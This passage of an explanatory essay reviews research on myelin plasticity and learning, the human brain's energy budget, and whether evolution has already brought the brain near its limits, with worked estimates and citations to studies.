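In 2014, neuroscientists in London put such mice on a running wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Deleting the gene had cut the mice's production of new oligodendrocytes to about a tenth of normal. Normal mice find the uneven wheel very difficult at first, but after about a week they can run as fast on it as on an ordinary one. The 32 mice without the gene improved during the week but remained slower on average than 36 control mice. A third of the controls ran further than the best mouse without the gene, although the two groups overlapped a lot.

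The researchers also let some mice learn the wheel first and deleted the gene afterwards. These mice ran as well as the controls, so new oligodendrocytes helped mice learn the skill but were not needed to use it. *Oligodendrocyte dynamics dictate cognitive performance outcomes of working memory training in mice* reports a similar result for mazes that test working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. Mice that could not make new oligodendrocytes improved much less with training. Among normal mice, those that made the most new cells during training did best.

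Several groups have found effects on long-term memory. Steadman, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Disruption of Oligodendrogenesis Impairs Memory Consolidation in Adult Mice*, trained mice for six days to find a platform in a pool of water, then deleted the gene in 21 of them and compared them with 28 controls. A day later, both groups searched in the right place equally well. After 28 days, the mice without the gene spent less time there than the controls. Deleting the gene 25 days after training had no such effect, so new oligodendrocytes seem to matter in the weeks when a memory is being consolidated. Rawlings-Mortimer and Johansen-Berg (2023), in *Rescue of Long-Term Spatial Memory by 7,8-Dihydroxyflavone in Mice with Reduced Oligodendrogenesis*, also found poor 28-day memory in mice that made fewer oligodendrocytes.

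Pan studied fear in mice by giving them mild shocks in a chamber and measuring how much of the time they froze when they returned to it. After 24 hours, there was no reliable difference between mice that could make new myelin and mice that couldn't, with 11 in each group. After 30 days, the mice that couldn't froze for 24 percentage points less of the time (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 40). A second group with the same deficit froze normally again after new shocks, so they had not lost the ability to freeze.

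Not every task fits the pattern. *Forelimb Motor Learning and Memory Consolidation Drives Distinct Oligodendrocyte Plasticity*, a more recent paper, describes mice learning a delicate reaching movement. Blocking new oligodendrocytes before training made the mice learn better, but blocking them afterwards made them retain the skill less well. In normal mice, oligodendrocyte production fell during learning and rose later. The review *From synapse to sheath* describes a similar sequence in existing myelin, which pulls back and leaves wider gaps in the first two weeks of learning a skill, before new segments form elsewhere. Losing insulation usually slows a signal, so this initial retraction would be surprising if the purpose were speed.

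It's also doubtful that all these effects come from myelin. In a later experiment with the uneven wheel, mice without *Myrf* were already learning less well after two or three hours. If new myelin takes weeks to mature, none could have matured by then, so the young cells must help in some other way at first. Because deleting *Myrf* stops every stage of making new oligodendrocytes, the experiments can't separate the effect of faster signals from anything else the cells do.

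### Evidence from people

The clearest evidence that brain signals can change speed in humans comes from childhood and early adulthood. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that signals along the long fibres of the cortex gradually doubled in speed with age. The delay fell by about 0.73 milliseconds a year before the age of ten and was still falling by about 0.43 milliseconds a year in the twenties. It reached a minimum of around 25 milliseconds after the age of 30. Myelin probably accounts for much of this change, but axons and synapses can mature too, and the recordings cannot separate their effects.

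Adults can also change the structure of their white matter, the part of the brain made up mostly of axons and their myelin. Scans show differences in the white matter of people who were learning to juggle or had practised the piano for years. *Oligodendroglia are emerging players in several forms of learning and memory* describes such findings as controversial at first but now established for learning movements. It is less certain that the differences are in myelin, because many of the scans measure how water moves through tissue, which also depends on the width and packing of axons. *Myelin plasticity and behaviour* cites one study that used scans more sensitive to myelin and found changes that accompanied changes in skilled movement, but it notes that other cells usually change at the same time. These findings don't show whether signals got faster.

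A trial in multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks myelin, comes closer because it measured a delay. The ReBUILD trial tested clemastine, an old allergy drug that prompts precursor cells to mature into cells that make myelin, on 50 patients with lasting damage to the nerve pathway from the eye. Half took the drug for 90 days and then a placebo for 60, while the other half took the placebo first. Doctors showed the patients a visual stimulus and timed the brain's response, which normally peaks after about 100 milliseconds. To enter, patients needed a delay of at least 118 milliseconds in one eye. ReBUILD also required enough surviving nerve fibres for new myelin to wrap, according to *The Cambridge Centre for Myelin Repair trial Two (CCMR Two)*, the protocol for a follow-up trial of clemastine combined with the diabetes drug metformin.

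*Visual outcome measures in clinical trials of remyelinating drugs* reports that clemastine shortened the delay by 1.7 milliseconds per eye (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 2.9). For an eye with a delay of 118 milliseconds, this would recover about a tenth of the lost time. The same review warns that trials of this design can give misleading results when a drug keeps working after patients switch to the placebo. A shorter delay doesn't prove that myelin has grown back, according to *Novel Molecular Leads for the Prevention of Damage*. *Myelin Repair as a Neuroprotective Strategy for Multiple Sclerosis* calls the benefit to patients "subtle".

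Even a much better result would not show that the drug could speed up a healthy brain. A damaged axon has lost most of its speed, and new myelin can restore some of it, but the myelin on a healthy axon is already close to the best thickness for the axon's width. To make a healthy brain much faster, a drug would have to add myelin to axons that normally have none.

Pan gave clemastine to healthy mice from three days before fear training until three weeks after it. The treated mice made more myelin, and a month after training they froze more than untreated mice. The drug had no such effect on mice that couldn't make new myelin. The treated mice also became more prone to fear in other settings, so their memory was stronger but apparently less precise. The experiment measured memory and gives no evidence that the mice thought faster.

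### Speed or timing?

Myelin plasticity may mainly serve to make signals arrive at the right time. Steadman and colleagues take this idea from a 2014 paper by Sinisa Pajevic and colleagues, and it would explain why new myelin matters for learning.

Suppose two neurons send signals to a third, one from 10 centimetres away and one from 5. If the long axon carries its signal at 5 metres a second and the short one at 2.5, both signals take 20 milliseconds and arrive together. If extra myelin then doubles the speed of the long axon only, its signal arrives 10 milliseconds before the other. By the time the second signal arrives, only 37 to 61 percent of the charge from the first is left, because the rest has leaked out of the receiving cell. The cell may therefore fail to fire because one of its inputs became faster, and slowing an axon could just as easily help it fire.

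Doubling the conduction speed of both axons would keep the signals together. That would be safer, but synapses and the brain's electrical rhythms would still run at their old pace, and some circuits may depend on a particular delay between regions.

Steadman and colleagues found some direct evidence for the timing account. They recorded brief ripples of activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and bursts called spindles in the cortex. After fear training, the ripples and spindles rose and fell together more closely in normal mice, but not in mice that couldn't make new myelin. Spindles and ripples were about 110 milliseconds apart, and neither training nor the missing gene changed that lag. So the two regions became better coordinated with no sign of a shorter delay, though a change of a few milliseconds would be hard to see in a lag that long. Electron microscope images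 from a few of the mice in the pool experiment showed more axons with myelin after training, but no thicker myelin.

The human recordings are harder to interpret. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that signals took 45 to 55 milliseconds along the longest fibres in children, and 30 to 40 along short fibres in the regions for touch and movement. In adults, signals took 20 to 30 milliseconds along both. The timing account would predict this convergence, but it would also happen if the long fibres had more room to improve. Slower responses also varied more in their timing, so faster signals may be more precise, and speed and timing need not conflict.

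More myelin can also make a brain less adaptable. In *Adolescent oligodendrogenesis and myelination restrict experience-dependent neuronal plasticity in adult visual cortex*, researchers blocked myelin production in adolescent mice, then closed one eye of each mouse in adulthood. The visual cortex of these mice changed its response to the closed eye, but the visual cortex of normal adults did not. Myelin seems to help stabilize mature circuits, which helps preserve a skill but could make it harder to learn a new one. However, *Microglia regulate central nervous system myelin growth and integrity* found no link between the number of myelinated axons in a mouse and how well it adapted when the task changed.

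### Does myelin save energy?

After each spike, an axon uses energy to pump out the sodium that entered. Myelin reduces the energy needed, because sodium enters mainly at the nodes and the wrapped membrane needs little charge. When disease removes the myelin, neurons need significantly more energy to maintain normal signalling, according to *Myelin Pathology in Alzheimer's Disease*.

But building myelin takes energy, and oligodendrocytes use more of it all the time just to stay alive. Suppose that the myelin on an axon saves an energy s on every spike, and that building and upkeep cost M a second when averaged over its lifetime. The myelin then saves energy overall only if

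firing rate > M / s

An axon that rarely fires could use less energy without myelin than with it, because maintaining the oligodendrocyte that wraps it also takes energy. Oligodendrocytes are very stable once they have formed, so the energy used to build them is spread over a long time, but their upkeep uses energy continuously. The preference for wrapping active axons therefore makes sense for saving energy as well as for learning. A drug that added myelin everywhere would wrap many quiet axons too, and might make the brain faster but less energy-efficient.

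### How much faster could a brain get?

A signal that travels 10 centimetres at 5 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds. Suppose a mental task takes 400 milliseconds and includes six such trips, one after another. Travel then takes 120 milliseconds, or 30 percent of the total. Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole task if signals travel faster.

| Speed of signals | Time for the task | Gain in speed |
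|---|---|---|
| As now | 400 ms | none |
| 13 percent faster | 386 ms | 4 percent |
| Twice as fast | 340 ms | 18 percent |
| Ten times as fast | 292 ms | 37 percent |
| Instant | 280 ms | 43 percent |

Giving every myelinated fibre the ideal thickness of myelin for its width would get a brain to the second row at best. Doubling the speed of every signal would take another change about as large as the one between childhood and adulthood. Adding myelin to bare axons could more than double the speed of some connections. However, many of these axons are short, so signals spend little time in them, and the extra myelin would take up space and push other parts of the brain further apart.

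Travel probably takes less than the assumed 30 percent of the time. The human estimate that comes closer to measuring travel alone is 13 metres a second, and at that speed the six trips take only 46 milliseconds. If the other 280 milliseconds stayed the same, even instant signals would make the task only 16 percent faster.

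## Where does the brain's energy go, and could a brain run on less?

The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body burns at rest. Its main fuel is glucose, a sugar in the blood. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, assumes that a young adult's brain uses 77 milligrams of glucose a minute, or 111 grams a day, which supplies 20 watts. The brain uses some of this energy to send signals and the rest to keep cells alive and ready to send them. A brain could run on less, but most of the known ways to save energy make it slower or less precise.

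### Why signals cost energy

Pumps in a neuron's membrane push sodium ions out and bring potassium ions in. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this keeps the inside of a resting cell about 60 millivolts more negative than the outside. For every three sodium ions it removes, a pump uses one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells make from glucose. When a channel opens, sodium flows in without using any ATP, but the pumps then use ATP to push it out again.

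The minimum energy a spike needs can be calculated from the size of the axon. Raising the voltage across one square micrometre of membrane by 100 millivolts takes about 6,000 sodium ions, and pumping them out takes about 2,000 ATP molecules. According to Lennie, the average neuron in the human cortex has 100 millimetres of axon, including all its local branches, with a diameter of 0.3 micrometres. That is about 94,000 square micrometres of membrane, so one spike needs at least 200 million ATP molecules for the axon alone. Lennie's own estimate for the axon is about four times as high, because some potassium leaves while sodium is still entering. The two flows cancel each other's effect on the voltage, but the pumps have to reverse both.

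Synapses use even more energy. The transmitter that a spike releases opens channels in the receiving cells, which then have to pump out the sodium that enters. Lennie assumes that each neuron makes 17,500 synapses and that half of them fail to release any transmitter on a given spike. On these assumptions, a spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules in total, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules of glucose. Synaptic currents account for 52 percent of this and the axon for 33 percent. One successful transmission at one synapse uses about 160,000 ATP molecules, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of glucose.

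### Signals and upkeep

In 2001, Laughlin and the neuroscientist David Attwell added up energy uses of this kind for rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the brain's cell bodies and most of its synapses. Laughlin gives the results as shares of the total in *Energy and the Designs of Brains*. Lennie scaled the same energy uses to human neurons, which have longer branches and more synapses, and fitted them to the measured energy use of the human cortex.

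| Use of energy | Rodent grey matter (Attwell and Laughlin) | Human cortex (Lennie) |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synaptic currents | 60% | 13% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 5% | under 2% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 10% | 38% |
| Other upkeep, such as replacing proteins | 25% | about 48% |

The difference comes mainly from how often the neurons fire. In the rodent budget, neurons fire several times a second, whereas in Lennie's human budget they average one spike every six seconds. Maintaining the resting voltage takes the same energy whether or not a cell fires, so it accounts for a larger share of the total when spikes are rare.

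Researchers have not settled which budget is more accurate for people. The neurologist Marcus Raichle, in *The restless brain*, reports estimates that signalling takes 60 to 80 percent of the brain's energy, though he advises caution about how they were derived. The difference matters because silencing every neuron would save about 65 percent of the brain's energy by the rodent budget but only about 15 percent by Lennie's.

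The estimated order of the two largest uses of signalling energy has also changed since 2001, when Attwell and Laughlin attributed 35 percent of the total to spikes and 25 percent to synaptic currents. According to *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, estimates for the mammalian cortex now commonly put synapses first.

In *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), Karbowski divides the cortex's energy use by its number of synapses. The result is 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second in primates, and about five times as much in rats and cats. These figures include upkeep, so only part of the energy is available for signaling. Even the full primate amount would power only one or two successful transmissions per second.

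### How many neurons can be busy at once?

Lennie estimated how much firing the human cortex's energy supply can support. Ion pumps use about half of the cortex's ATP, and most of that half goes to maintaining the resting voltage. The rest of the pumps' share, 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a minute, is available for spikes in 19 billion neurons. Dividing it by the number of neurons and the ATP the pumps use per spike gives an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

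A neuron that signals strongly might fire 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 a second. The cortex has only enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, so at most one neuron in 312 (50 divided by 0.16) can signal strongly at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

The exact figure is sensitive to the assumptions because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps took 40 percent of the ATP instead of 50, the rate the energy supply could support would fall to 0.02 spikes a second. At 60 percent it would rise to 0.30. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once, all in ways that reduced the energy used per spike, the rate reached 0.94 spikes a second, or about one busy neuron in 53. So the estimated share of busy neurons could be wrong by a factor of several and still be a small minority.

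Zheng and Meister found that people do one thing at a time, but this limit on firing is probably not the cause. One neuron in 312 is still about 60 million active neurons, and a simple decision needs only about 2,000 in the model that Zheng and Meister discuss. The energy budget could therefore support tens of thousands of decision circuits of that size at once, though Lennie does suggest that limited energy makes some form of selective attention necessary.

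### Hard thinking barely raises the total

The brain uses only about 5 percent more energy during effortful tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), which describes a review of research by Jamadar (2025). For a 20-watt brain, that is one extra watt. An hour of hard thinking would add 3,600 joules, which is less than one food calorie and about a quarter of a gram of glucose. Raichle credits the finding to Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues, who reported it more than 50 years before his own paper.

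Energy use can change much more in individual regions than in the brain as a whole. Lennie cites measurements in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about 50 percent when people looked at a flickering pattern, compared with being in darkness or having their eyes closed. He calculates that even then, only between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons there would be strongly active.

When somebody starts on a crossword, the brain uses one extra watt, but the thinking also depends on the 20 watts it uses at rest. A resting brain is still sending signals and maintaining the synapses that store everything the person knows. Because this activity continues regardless, a person cannot save much energy by thinking less.

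### Communication and computation

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the cortex's energy use into communication and computation. Communication carries information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation turns inputs into something new.

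In Levy and Calvert's account, each neuron uses its inputs to estimate something, such as whether there is a horizontal bar in view, and the time between its spikes encodes the estimate. The energy for computation is what the neuron needs to pump back out the ions that excitatory synapses let in during that time. The energy for communication includes what is needed to produce spikes, maintain the resting voltage of the axons and recycle transmitter. They count synapse building separately, at 27 percent of the cortex's power. *Brain Power*, a commentary on their paper, takes this as a sign that more than a quarter of the energy a brain uses goes to continued learning.

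The 35 to 1 ratio of communication to computation depends heavily on how the two are defined and how much energy each is estimated to use. An earlier version of the paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave a ratio of a little over 20 to 1. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) defined computation more narrowly, so communication took 99.998 percent of the energy, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1. In Lennie's estimates, synaptic currents account for half the energy used by spikes, so the ratio is only about 5 or 6 to 1, even if all the energy neurons use at rest counts as communication.

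If communication uses about 35 times as much energy as computation, eliminating the energy used for computation would reduce the combined total by less than 3 percent, whereas halving the energy used for communication would reduce it by almost half. But neurons need to communicate, because a neuron's estimate is useless until other cells receive it. To use less energy, a brain would need shorter connections, fewer spikes, or spikes that each use less energy.

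### Savings the brain already makes

Some spikes already use close to the minimum energy. Alle and colleagues (2009) found little wasted ion flow in thin axons of the rat hippocampus, where the sodium channels mostly shut before much potassium leaves. If all the axons in Lennie's energy budget worked at the minimum, a spike would use a quarter less energy, and the sustainable firing rate would rise from 0.16 to about 0.21 spikes a second. Saving energy this way probably makes axons a little slower, because a spike lasts longer if potassium flows out later, and the axon cannot fire again until the spike is over.

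Firing rarely also saves energy. Consider a group of 100 neurons in which the pattern of active cells carries the message. By Lennie's figures, a strongly active neuron uses about 140 times as much energy on spikes as a resting one uses on its voltage. Counting a neuron's resting cost as one unit gives these totals:

| Active neurons | Information in the pattern | Energy | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
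| 1 | 6.6 bits | 240 units | 36 units |
| 3 | 17.3 bits | 520 units | 30 units |
| 50 | 96 bits | 7,100 units | 74 units |

If only one cell in a group of 100 is active, the group conveys very little information for the energy used to maintain the 99 silent cells. If 50 are active, the spikes use too much energy. The most energy-efficient code has about 3 percent of the cells active, which is also the figure Lennie takes from a more general analysis. But a group with three active cells conveys less than a fifth as much information at a time as a group with 50. Lennie also calculates that the cortex has enough energy for less than a tenth of it to work at even the 3 percent level at any one time.

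Unreliable synapses save energy too, since a synapse that releases no transmitter opens no channels in the receiving cell. In Lennie's budget, raising the failure rate from 20 to 80 percent doubles the firing rate the energy supply can sustain, from 0.12 to 0.24 spikes a second. Failures lose information, but some of it may not matter. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* tested this in a simulated network that had to recognise objects in complicated images, a task a network can still do after losing a lot of detail.

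A brain may also save energy by predicting its input. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, simulated networks trained to use as little energy as possible learned to predict sensory signals and inhibit the ones they expected. This need not reduce accuracy as long as the predictions are good, although the circuits that make the predictions also use energy.

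### Why axons can't get much thinner

Halving the width of every axon in Lennie's budget would halve their energy use and cut the total cost of a spike by about 16 percent. It would also slow the signal by 30 to 50 percent, depending on which rule holds for very thin axons. (Myelin would save less still. Lennie estimates that wrapping every axon within the cortex would raise the affordable firing rate only from 0.16 to 0.18.)

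Thinner axons also produce more accidental spikes. Halving the average width would bring it to 0.15 micrometres, the noise limit that Laughlin described. He, Aldo Faisal and John White calculated that limit in 2005 by simulating individual ion channels. The rate of accidental spikes climbs steeply below a diameter of 0.2 micrometres. Scientific American reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

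Even six spikes a second is hard to reconcile with Lennie's budget, which allows an average of one every six seconds. Either very few axons are that thin, or one of the calculations is substantially wrong. Either way, shrinking axons further would save little energy.

Thin axons would be more reliable if their channels were stiffer, because heat would not open them so easily. But Laughlin told Scientific American that switching a stiffer channel takes more work, so the neuron would spend more energy controlling it. His simulations suggest that a warmer brain would have fewer accidental spikes and shorter delays, but an animal has to spend energy to keep its brain warmer.

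### The price of speed and precision

Laughlin calls speed and precision the "two expensive commodities" that an efficient brain should use as sparingly as it can. Both take a lot of energy because of the properties of ion channels.

Suppose that a neuron produces its signal with N channels, each opening partly at random. The average current grows in proportion to N, but the random variation grows only with √N, so

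precision ∝ N / √N = √N

The energy needed to pump the ions back grows in proportion to the number of channels, but precision grows with the square root of that number. Doubling the precision therefore takes four times as many channels and four times the energy.

How fast a neuron can respond depends on how long its membrane takes to charge, which is the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacity to store charge. To halve that time, the cell has to halve the resistance by keeping twice as many channels open. Twice as many ions then leak through, and the pumps have to move twice as many back, even when the cell is sending no signal.

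Real cells show the same pattern. Laughlin and his colleagues compared the light-sensitive cells of four species of fly and found that the larger, more capable cells used more energy, even in the dark, and used more energy per bit. Laughlin also cites a study by Kristin Koch and colleagues of the cells that send signals from the guinea pig's eye down the optic nerve. Cells known as brisk cells transmit about 40 bits a second at one bit a spike, while sluggish cells transmit 20 bits a second at three bits a spike. A brisk cell therefore sends twice as much information but needs about six times as many spikes. The guinea pig sends 64 percent of its visual information through sluggish cells.

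These costs limit how fast a biological brain could run. Lennie calculates that a tenfold increase in spikes would more than double the cortex's energy use. At 13 spikes per neuron per second, the cortex would use more energy than a whole human body normally does.

A faster brain could still use less energy per task. If everything in Lennie's cortex ran ten times as fast, spikes and the resting voltage would both use ten times as much energy per second, assuming other upkeep stayed the same. The cortex would need between five and six times its present power, but it would finish each task in a tenth of the time and so use a little over half the energy. The saving comes from the other upkeep, which would run for only a tenth as long per task. This estimate is generous, because it leaves out the wider axons needed to carry signals faster and assumes that cells wear out no sooner.

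### Pigeons and hungry mice

The average neuron seems to use almost the same amount of energy in different mammals. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that average glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human neuron as in a rat's, so a human neuron with a similar energy supply has to fire less often.

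Von Eugen and colleagues (2022) found that pigeon neurons use about a third as much glucose as mammalian neurons. If human neurons could run on that little glucose, a human brain would need about 7 watts.

It is much less clear whether they could do so without losing ability. A neuron that used a third of the glucose but had only a third of the synapses would use just as much glucose per synapse. Bird neurons are small and closely packed, which shortens their connections and reduces the energy needed for each spike, but smaller cells also have less room for synapses. A fair comparison would measure the energy a pigeon and a mammal use to do the same task equally fast and well. Still, the pigeon shows that a working vertebrate brain can run on far less glucose per neuron than mammalian brains use.

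Padamsey and colleagues (2022) found that when mice had been short of food, their visual cortex used less energy and became less precise. Less current flowed through the synapses, but the neurons became easier to excite, so they fired about as often as before. The neurons' responses were more variable, and a cell that normally responded to edges at one angle responded to a wider range of angles. The hungry mice were also worse at telling similar images apart.

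A mouse's visual cortex can run on less energy than it normally uses, and does so when food is scarce. When the mouse is well fed, the extra energy helps it see fine differences. A human brain might also be able to run on less, but its perception would probably be less precise.

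## Has evolution already made the human brain about as good as a brain can be?

Evolution has probably left few ways to improve the brain without large drawbacks for an animal that had to find all its own food and give birth without surgery. The evidence that no brain could think better than a human one is much weaker.

### The case for a near-optimum

Scientific American assembled the case from interviews with Laughlin, Balasubramanian, Karbowski and other researchers. It goes roughly like this:

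1. A brain could improve by having more neurons, denser neurons, more connections or faster axons.
2. Each of these changes uses more energy, makes signals noisier, produces more heat or lengthens delays.
3. Evolution has had some 600 million years to find the best balance between these costs and the benefits.
4. So the human brain is probably close to the best that neurons can do.

Adding neurons to a brain uses more energy and lengthens delays, packing them more densely requires thin axons that fire by accident, and speeding up signals requires thick axons that take up too much room.

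Connections take a lot of resources because their number grows so quickly as a brain adds units. Hofman (2014) points out in *Evolution of the human brain* that a brain with U units would need U(U − 1) links to connect each unit directly to every other, so doubling the units would roughly quadruple the wiring. Real brains have far fewer links. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to travel between any two modules in about two steps. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this is a way of coping with the wiring problem, not a sign of a smarter brain.

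It is less clear that evolution has found the best balance. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, argues that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals, although their brains look very different. Biologists often take such convergence as a sign that little room for improvement remains, but bees and people share this arrangement and differ enormously in ability, so the arrangement alone can't set a tight limit. It may be a local optimum that every lineage reached because they all started with the same kinds of cell.

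Researchers also disagree about what the brain would be optimal for. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* notes that many features of the cortex are nearly the same from the smallest mammals to the largest, which suggests that they are optimal in some sense. Researchers have proposed that the cortex minimises delays, wiring length, volume, or some combination of these, none of which is the same as maximising intelligence.

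The list of possible improvements also leaves out how a brain uses its neurons. Two brains with the same number of neurons and equally fast axons could differ in how well they learn, or in how much tissue they devote to reasoning rather than smell. Zheng and Meister doubt that poor hardware explains why people think one step at a time, so a better-organised brain might work much better without any of the four changes.

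### How large could a useful brain be?

Hofman's answer is about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two and a half times the present size. He based it on how the parts of the brain grow from small monkeys up to humans. Grey matter grows almost in step with the whole brain, as brain volume to the power 0.985. White matter grows faster, as brain volume to the power 1.241. It fills 9 percent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 percent of a human's, and by Hofman's curve it would fill about half of a 3,000 cubic centimetre brain.

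Whatever grey and white matter leave over belongs to the parts below the cortex, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. These stop growing once the cortex and its wiring take up all of any added volume. It follows from the two exponents that this happens when

0.985 × grey share + 1.241 × white share = 1

Beyond that size, the cortex could grow only if the rest of the brain shrank. Hofman expects such a brain to become worse at combining information, even with more neurons in its cortex.

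The result is very sensitive to its inputs. White matter's share rises only with volume to the power 0.241, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in the volume. Hofman's curve gives a white-matter share of 41 percent for a brain of human size, but the real figure is about 35 percent. If the same curve starts from 35 percent, the peak moves to about 6,700 cubic centimetres. A peak at 3,500 also implies that grey matter fills about 38 percent of the human brain, but Hofman elsewhere gives 50 percent. With 50 percent for grey matter and 35 percent for white, the peak falls to about 2,800 cubic centimetres.

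Hofman also describes a rival model by John Prothero and John Sundsten. The fibres from each fold of the cortex have to leave through the opening at the fold's base. In their model, the combined area of these openings increases as brains grow and fold more, until the brain reaches 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the area shrinks and the folds become harder to connect.

Heat and energy set a much looser limit. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and a larger heart could pump more of it. Hofman cites calculations by Peter Cochrane and colleagues indicating that heat and energy alone are unlikely to constrain the brain until it is at least ten times its present size. At the present rate per gram, a brain that large would use about 200 watts. With the 80 watts used by the rest of a resting body, the total comes to about 5,800 food calories a day. The body might cope with the heat,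 but few animals could find that much food.

Both models of folding and wiring assume that a larger brain would keep the present primate layout. The same method applied to rodents would have ruled out a brain with as many neurons as a human's. Elephants already have brains of about 5 kilograms, with a different layout, though the extra size doesn't make them smarter than people. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later revision of the same article, reports that 97 percent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement.

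Hofman nevertheless concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with a peak at two and a half times the present brain size, unless ability rises very little before that peak.

### Food, fire and birth

Food may have limited the human brain long before wiring did. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, and their brains use about 9 percent of their calories. Even so, they have to spend up to eight hours a day foraging. Humans have 86 billion neurons, and their brains use 20 percent of their calories.

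Herculano-Houzel told Scientific American that cooking made this possible, because heat makes plants easier to digest and helps to get the fat out of carcasses. She says human ancestors began cooking around 1.5 million years ago. Around then, the number of neurons rose from perhaps 40 billion in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus*, and later to 86 billion. The match in timing is only suggestive. But if she is right, a shortage of calories stopped our ancestors' brains from growing to their present size, and growth resumed when the shortage eased. That would suggest that extra neurons were still useful.

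Birth was another constraint. Walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, which limits the size of a newborn's head. A baby could be born with a smaller head and grow more afterwards, but a longer childhood was much more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

### Why haven't people evolved to be smarter already?

Even so, there is reason to doubt that easy improvements exist. If a simple mutation made people much smarter without drawbacks, it should have appeared long ago and spread. In *Algernon's Law*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) turned this into a rule that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The name comes from a mouse in a Daniel Keyes story, made brilliant by an operation whose effects don't last. The rule is thought to hold partly because each region of the brain evolved to work with the others as they are,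 so strengthening one may disrupt the rest.

However, the rule concerns evolutionary disadvantage, and a change that leaves a person with fewer descendants can still benefit that person. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, use this difference to sort promising enhancements from doubtful ones. For any proposed enhancement they ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?", which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

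**The trade-offs may have changed.** A brain of 3,500 cubic centimetres would use about 50 watts at the present rate per gram, 30 more than today's brain. The difference comes to about 620 food calories a day. Needing that much more food could have been fatal in a lean season on the savannah, but now it costs about as much as a large sandwich. Caesarean sections have also loosened the limit on head size. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that people today might gain from a greater capacity for mathematics and reading, even if it left less of the cortex for smell or for finding their way by landmarks. Concentrating hard enough to lose track of the surroundings might have made a hunter-gatherer miss a predator, but it mostly helps an office worker.

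**People may want things that natural selection does not favour.** Selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring. A gene that made its carriers brilliant mathematicians but slightly less likely to have children would tend to disappear, though many parents might choose it for a child. People also value contraception, for example, a technology that selection would never have produced.

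**Evolution may have been unable to get there.** Bostrom and colleagues divide this answer further:

- No animal could grow a silicon chip, however useful one might be inside a skull.
- Some improvements lie across a valley from a local optimum. The appendix may be one case, because a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so there may be no gradual route to having none.
- Good mutations spread slowly. One that raises the number of surviving offspring by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. (They call this mutation recessive, but the figure is right for one in which each copy helps. If only people with two copies benefited, it would take around 10 million generations, because at first hardly anyone would have two.)

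The test also counts against some proposals. Caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, and the need to save energy would be a good explanation for why people sleep so much. But sleep has other functions that scientists don't understand well, and a drug that reduced sleep might interfere with them. Harms can also be hard to notice when they appear at a different age from the benefits. For example, a variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but lowers the risk of diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain.

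Passing the test doesn't show that an enhancement exists. Good answers are easy to make up afterwards, and Bostrom and colleagues urge caution about claims that evolution could not have found something. Still, the method has had at least one success. In 2021 they noted that attempts to reduce appetite had achieved little, but argued that the challenge did not rule out a solution using technology not much beyond what already existed. Effective appetite-reducing drugs such as semaglutide have since come into wide use.

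### Differences between people

People differ widely in ability, although their brains are made of the same kinds of cells and use about the same power. Some people are much more capable than average, so the ordinary human brain is not already as capable as human tissue allows.

Brain size explains only a little of the variation in cognitive ability. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between the two, and the 2021 version of their chapter gives about 0.4. Squaring these correlations shows that 11 to 16 percent of the variation in ability is associated with size. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 5 or 6 points above average. These figures may be too high, since studies that find no correlation are less likely to be published. The correlation also doesn't prove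 that larger brains cause higher ability, because good nutrition in childhood could increase both.

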